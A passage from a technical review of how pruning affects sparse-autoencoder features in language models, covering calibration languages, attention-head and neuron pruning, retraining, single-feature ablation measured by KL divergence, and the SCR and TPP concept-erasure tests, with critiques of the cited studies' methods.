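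Calibrating in the right language did much less to preserve factual knowledge. Kurz and colleagues asked questions that the model had to answer from memory. After pruning with Wanda, its score on English questions fell from 38.3 to 19.4 with English calibration, 19.6 with Spanish and 18.4 with Arabic. On German questions, it fell from 26.8 to 6.0 with German calibration and 7.0 with Russian. German calibration did help SparseGPT on these questions, but the score was still only 10.5. A calibration sample in the right language is still unlikely to mention the facts being tested, so one wouldn't expect it to protect them.

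To explain this, Kurz and colleagues examined activations in the pruned models and concluded that pruning harms features common to all languages more than language-specific ones. They separated the two kinds of feature without an SAE, by averaging the activations for each language and finding the few directions along which these averages differ. They treated the part of an activation along those directions as language-specific and the rest as language-agnostic. In the middle layers, SparseGPT changed the language-agnostic part more.

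The comparison is uneven, which weakens this result as evidence that pruning destroys generic features. With seven languages, the language-specific part can have at most seven of the 4,096 dimensions, so a random disturbance would put over 99.8% of its squared size into the language-agnostic part. If the measure uses absolute changes, as its description suggests, the result is close to inevitable. A fairer comparison would divide each change by the original size of that part, or by its number of dimensions.

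Their second analysis suggests the opposite. They sorted neurons in the feed-forward layers by how evenly they fire across languages. The most language-specific neurons fired least often, and pruning changed their firing patterns the most. Neurons that fired evenly across languages hardly changed. The language-specific neurons also had large outputs, so the idea that strong signals survive doesn't obviously fit either.

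But this measure can exaggerate the damage to rare neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of German tokens and on nothing else, and pruning makes it fire on an extra 0.2% of tokens in all seven languages. It now fires on 1.2% of German tokens and 0.2% of tokens in each other language. Its effective number of languages, calculated with the same entropy formula that could be used to count subjects, rises from 1 to 4.9. After the same change, a neuron that fires on half of all tokens in every language would stay at 7. The German neuron has become less selective, which matters, but it still fires on every German token where it fired before.

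Kurz and colleagues' results didn't consistently hold in models with 35 and 70 billion weights. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) tested calibration languages for removing whole experts (the blocks of weights the model switches between) from mixture-of-experts models. English calibration was competitive in all seven languages tested when enough experts remained, but a mismatch between the calibration and test languages mattered more when few did. Both results suggest that a large enough model can retain what the calibration sample leaves out, at least until pruning gets severe.

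### Whole neurons and attention heads

When pruning removes whole neurons, the rule can directly determine whether rarely active ones are kept. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, measured how often each neuron in an image classifier had an output of zero, removed those with the most frequent zeros, and retrained the network. They could remove many neurons this way without losing accuracy. The method removes rarely active neurons by design, so no experiment is needed to establish that it is biased against them.

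Hu and colleagues took the preserved accuracy as a sign that silent neurons are redundant. Later work on image classifiers by Hooker and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this, because average accuracy can hold steady while accuracy falls on a minority of images. A neuron that fires on one image in a thousand can't affect the average much, even if that image can't be classified correctly without it.

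Pruning appears more likely to keep specialised units when those units are attention heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gradually switched off heads in translation models while training the models further. In one English–Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard translation score. The heads that lasted longest tended to have a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

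"Specialised" has a different meaning here than in the conclusion that Borobia and colleagues reached. A head that attends to the previous word has one narrow function, but it performs that function in every sentence, whatever the subject. In the terms of the SAE debate, it is closer to a frequent, generic feature, so its survival is, if anything, evidence that pruning favours generic features. The training also kept heads according to their effect on translation, which favours heads that help with every sentence.

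### Retraining after pruning

In both of those studies, the network trained further after losing units, as did most pruned networks before large language models. Borobia and colleagues, Duan, and Gupte and colleagues did not retrain their networks. Retraining could change which features survive, since it can restore a damaged feature or build a replacement.

Retraining should favour frequent features because the training text contains more examples that activate them. Ten million tokens of ordinary text would include 100,000 that activate a feature with a firing rate of 1%, but only 100 that activate a feature with a firing rate of 0.001%. If pruning damages frequent features most and retraining repairs them best, the final network could show no bias, or rare features could end up more damaged than frequent ones. Hooker and colleagues' networks, which could adapt as they lost weights, lost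 accuracy disproportionately on rare attributes.

The closest thing to a test of features after retraining comes from image networks. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly pruned and retrained a classifier and counted the units that matched a human-labelled concept, such as a type of object or texture. The count stayed about the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights, around the point where accuracy began to fall, so pruning with retraining need not make a network less interpretable. But they did not follow individual units from the unpruned network to the pruned one, so units for common concepts could have replaced units for rare ones without changing the count.

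A useful experiment would be to prune Llama 3.2 1B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, measure feature survival by firing rate, fine-tune the remaining weights on a few hundred million tokens, and measure survival again with the same frozen SAE. The model is small enough that this would take little compute.

The table sets out the conditions that researchers have tested and the direction of any bias they found.

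| Study | What they removed | Amount | Retraining | Model | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues | Weights, by magnitude or Wanda | 20–60% | No | Language, 1–2 billion weights | Rare features match more often |
| Duan | Weights, by magnitude | 16–18% | No | Language, 0.07–2 billion | Rarer features survive better, but the rarest are missing |
| Gupte and colleagues | Weights, by all three rules | 25–50% | No | Language, 0.07–9 billion | Untested |
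| Kurz and colleagues | Weights, by SparseGPT | Several levels | No | Language, 8 billion | Rare, language-specific neurons change most |
| Jin and colleagues | Weights, by SparseGPT | Up to 70% or so | No | Language, 13–33 billion | Facts go before general skills |
| Wu and colleagues | Weights or whole layers | Various | No | Language, 8–9 billion | Popular facts usually suffer more |
| Hooker and colleagues | Weights, by magnitude | 30–90% | During pruning | Image classifiers | Rare attributes suffer more |
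| Hu and colleagues | Neurons, by share of zeros | Various | Yes | Image classifiers | Rarely active neurons go first, by design |
| Voita and colleagues | Attention heads | Up to 38 of 48 or more | Yes | Translation | Heads with a clear function last longest |
| Frankle and Bau | Weights, by magnitude | Beyond 90% | Yes | Image classifiers | Untested |
| None found | Neurons, heads or layers, measured with SAE features | – | Either | Language | Untested |
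| None found | Weights, measured with SAE features | – | Yes | Language | Untested |
| None found | Weights, measured with SAE features by firing rate | – | No | Language, over 2 billion | Untested |

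## Whether surviving features still affect the model's output

A feature can keep its direction in a pruned model but no longer affect the model's output. Its effect on predictions depends on the later layers that read that direction. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 layers follow layer 12, and pruning removes weights from all of them. If it removed the weights that read the direction for French text, the feature at layer 12 would still fire on French and would count as surviving with either a retrained or a frozen SAE, but it would no longer make French words more likely.

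A feature can also lose its match and still affect the output. If its direction turns by 50°, it no longer counts as matched, but a later weight vector aligned with the old direction would still receive 64% of the signal if the feature fired as strongly as before. Other features might also take over its function. "Destroyed" could therefore mean that a feature has no match or that the model has lost what the feature did, and survival rates measure only whether it has a match.

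### Removing one feature at a time

Borobia and colleagues tested whether features that survive pruning matter more to the model's output. They took the 100 features with the best matches between the unpruned and pruned models and the 100 with the worst, and removed each one separately:

1. Pass the activations at the chosen layer through the SAE.
2. Set the activation of one feature to zero.
3. Rebuild the activations from the remaining features and put the result back into the model.
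4. Compare the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt with the original ones.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives each possible token a probability p and the altered model gives it q, then

KL divergence = sum of p · ln(p / q)

This measure is zero when the predictions are identical and increases as they differ more. The table gives averages over 64 prompts of 256 tokens each. The last column shows the share of variance in the activations that each model's own SAEs failed to reconstruct.

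| Model | Pruning | KL, best-matched | KL, worst-matched | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.695 | 0.696 | 36.7% |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.268 | 0.266 | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.907 | 0.896 | 40.9% |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.684 | 0.686 | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.497 | 0.498 | 35.6% |
| | Wanda, 30% | 0.565 | 0.566 | 37.3% |

The two groups never differ by more than 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival does not predict importance, because cosine similarity captures the direction a feature encodes but not how much the model relies on it. They also found that removing a feature had less effect in the pruned Gemma models than in the originals. They suggest that pruning forces these models to spread information over more features, and that Llama, where the effect rose, may compensate differently.

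### What the test probably measured

The near-perfect agreement between the groups is suspicious. In step 3, the altered model loses both the chosen feature and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which is more than a third of the variance. The paper describes comparing this model with the untouched one. If that description is accurate, every measurement in both groups includes reconstruction error, which could easily obscure the effect of removing one feature.

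This criticism is this report's own and is based on the published description of the method. The released code should show whether the comparison run also passed through the SAE. It probably did not, because the reported values are far too large to be the effect of single features. A KL divergence of 0.695 means that tokens the original model would have produced become about half as likely, on a geometric average. Removing one of 9,216 features seems unlikely to have that large an effect typically.

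It is even harder for a rare feature to produce an average KL divergence of 0.695. The 64 prompts contain 16,384 tokens, so a feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would fire only once or twice. Setting it to zero changes nothing in the prompts where it doesn't fire. If it fired in two prompts, the KL divergence in those two would have to average about 22, which would make the original model's tokens more than a billion times less likely. Borobia and colleagues measured the output at the final token of each prompt. Even a feature with the average firing rate would fire on less than one of those 64 tokens on average, although it could also affect the output through earlier tokens.

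Reconstruction error could hide a real difference between the groups. Suppose that it contributes 0.690 to both figures for the unpruned Gemma 3 and, for simplicity, that the effects add up. The best-matched features would then contribute 0.005 and the worst-matched 0.006, a 20% difference that would appear in the table as 0.1%.

It might also explain why the values changed after pruning. The KL divergence fell in the two models where the SAEs' unexplained variance fell, and both rose in Llama. With only three models, this could be chance, and the sizes of the changes don't match. In Gemma 3, the KL divergence fell by 61% but the unexplained variance fell by only 5%. However, the pruned Gemma 3 was already badly damaged, so its predictions may have been less sensitive to a poor reconstruction. This explanation doesn't require pruning to have spread information over more features.

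The test would have another gap even if reconstruction error were negligible. The worst-matched features of the unpruned model have, by definition, no close counterpart in the new dictionary. Borobia and colleagues don't specify which 100 "worst-matched" features they removed from the pruned model. If these came from the new dictionary, some may be features that pruning created, and their effect on the output would not show whether the old ones still work. Yet Borobia and colleagues cite the equal effects as a sign that frequent features are "destroyed" in their geometry but not in their function.

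### Isolating the effect of a feature

A better test would subtract only the feature's own contribution from the real activations:

x_new = x − z_j · (s ∘ d_j)

As before, z_j is the feature's activation and d_j its decoder direction. The vector s holds the standard deviation of each dimension, and multiplying by it entry by entry (∘) undoes the rescaling that these SAEs apply to their inputs. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, so comparing the result with the untouched model measures only the feature's effect. Comparing the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature would also work, but it would measure that effect in a model the reconstruction had already disturbed.

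Researchers could test whether a feature keeps its role after pruning by using a frozen SAE to remove it from both the unpruned and the pruned model, then comparing the effects on the output. They should compare the models only on tokens where the feature fires, which for a rare feature means searching far more text than 64 prompts.

A quicker check is to repeat the original test without removing any feature. If the KL divergence for the unpruned Gemma 3 is still near 0.69, the published figures are almost entirely reconstruction error.

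A feature's measured importance depends on whether the test covers all tokens or only those where the feature fires. Suppose that removing a rare feature causes a KL divergence of 0.5 when it fires, on 0.01% of tokens, and removing a frequent one causes 0.02, on 1% of tokens. The rare feature has 25 times the effect when it is active, but averaged over all tokens, the frequent one has four times the effect. An engineer worried about one dangerous behaviour would care about the effect when the feature is active, while perplexity mostly reflects the average over all tokens.

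Removing features one at a time can also understate their role, because other features may carry the same information. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that setting features to zero removes a concept completely only if researchers have found all the features that represent it. Two of the tests in *SAEBench*, their collection of tests for SAEs, therefore remove features in groups.

### Removing a concept

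Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced both tests. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) asks whether removing a few features can cure a classifier of a bad habit. One version works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell professors from nurses using the model's activations on short biographies. Every professor in the training set is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns to rely on gender.
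2. Find the SAE features most closely tied to gender and set them to zero.
3. Test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that removing the gender features achieves. For example, if the biased classifier is right 60% of the time and a classifier trained properly on profession is right 90% of the time, the possible improvement is 30 percentage points. If removing the gender features raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 69%, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

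Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether one concept can be removed without affecting others. It uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and removes the features most relevant to one class. If removing the nurse features lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 6 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 points on average, the score is the difference, 0.045.

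Gupte and colleagues applied both tests in their 2026 study of pruned models, removing ten features at a time. The table gives averages over all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The prediction score measures how well the model predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, from 0 (as badly as when zeros replace them) to 1 (as well as with the real activations).

| Pruning, 50% | Prediction score | SCR | TPP |
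|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.987 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.968 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.987 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.986 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the SCR score by 36% and the TPP score by 71%, but the prediction score by only 2%. The contrast was sharper at layer 12, which Borobia and colleagues also studied. There, SCR fell from 0.292 to 0.102 and TPP from 0.025 to 0.006, while the prediction score was 0.974. So an SAE can still reconstruct activations well enough to preserve the model's predictions when its individual features have become much less useful for separating concepts.

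In Gupte and colleagues' tables, magnitude pruning had the best score of the three rules on either SCR or TPP in seven of the 26 layers, although they write that it did worst on every measure in every layer. In layers 21 to 23, its SCR score was higher than the unpruned model's. The two tests also gave conflicting results for other models. Magnitude pruning left SCR unchanged in Mistral 7B but more than halved TPP, whereas in Pythia-70M it reduced SCR nearly to zero and lowered TPP by only 17%.

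### A classifier is not the model's output

Neither test measures the model's behaviour, although Gupte and colleagues interpret a low SCR score as a sign that removing a feature no longer changes that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that both tests need only the SAE and stored activations, with no further run of the model. The classifier takes the SAE's output directly as input, so the model's later layers are not involved. A feature could therefore score perfectly on both tests even if pruning had removed every weight that uses it.

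*SAEBench* includes a test called RAVEL that runs the model. It replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Gupte and colleagues did not use RAVEL, but running it before and after pruning would show whether features can still change the output, provided that the pruned model could still recall the facts.

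The reliability of SCR and TPP is also in doubt. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the tests five times on one SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. When the test removed ten features, two SCR scores had to differ by at least 0.031 to be reliably different, so the average fall of 0.102 under magnitude pruning is too large to be noise. TPP was much noisier, with a standard deviation of 16–39% of the score when few features were removed. Averaging over 26 layers should cut this noise to about a fifth, which makes the fall in average TPP from 0.045 to 0.013 believable, but the TPP scores for single layers are mostly too noisy to interpret.

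A difference in scores can be reliable without reflecting what the test is meant to measure. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. With ten features removed, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. The correlation for SCR was 0.65, but a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers avoid both tests. Chanin compared different SAEs on the same activations, while Gupte and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and changed the model, so a fall in their scores may still reflect real damage. But the size of the fall is hard to interpret because a perfect SAE can score lower than a flawed one.

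### Which features the two tests examine

The way these tests select features makes it hard to infer anything about rare ones from the results. Each feature gets a score for each concept:

score = (d · P) × (mean activation on texts with the concept − mean activation on texts without it)

The first term measures how well the feature's decoder direction d lines up with the classifier's weights P. The second filters out frequent features that fire equally on both kinds of text (Karvonen et al., 2024), which excludes many of the most generic features.

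The second term also lowers the ranking of features that seldom fire on texts with the concept. For example, two features might line up equally well with the classifier and never fire on texts without the concept. If one fires at strength 2 on half of the tokens in texts with the concept, its difference in means is 1.0. If the other fires at strength 20 on 1% of those tokens, its difference is 0.2, so it is much less likely to be among the ten features removed.

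But a feature that is common in nurses' biographies may be rare in ordinary web text, where Borobia and colleagues measured firing rates, so the ten features could belong to almost any of their five groups. They may also not be the same ten before and after pruning, because the standard procedure trains new classifiers and selects features again for each model. Recording which features the tests removed and how often those features fire in ordinary text would at least show whether the loss under magnitude pruning involved mainly rare or frequent ones.
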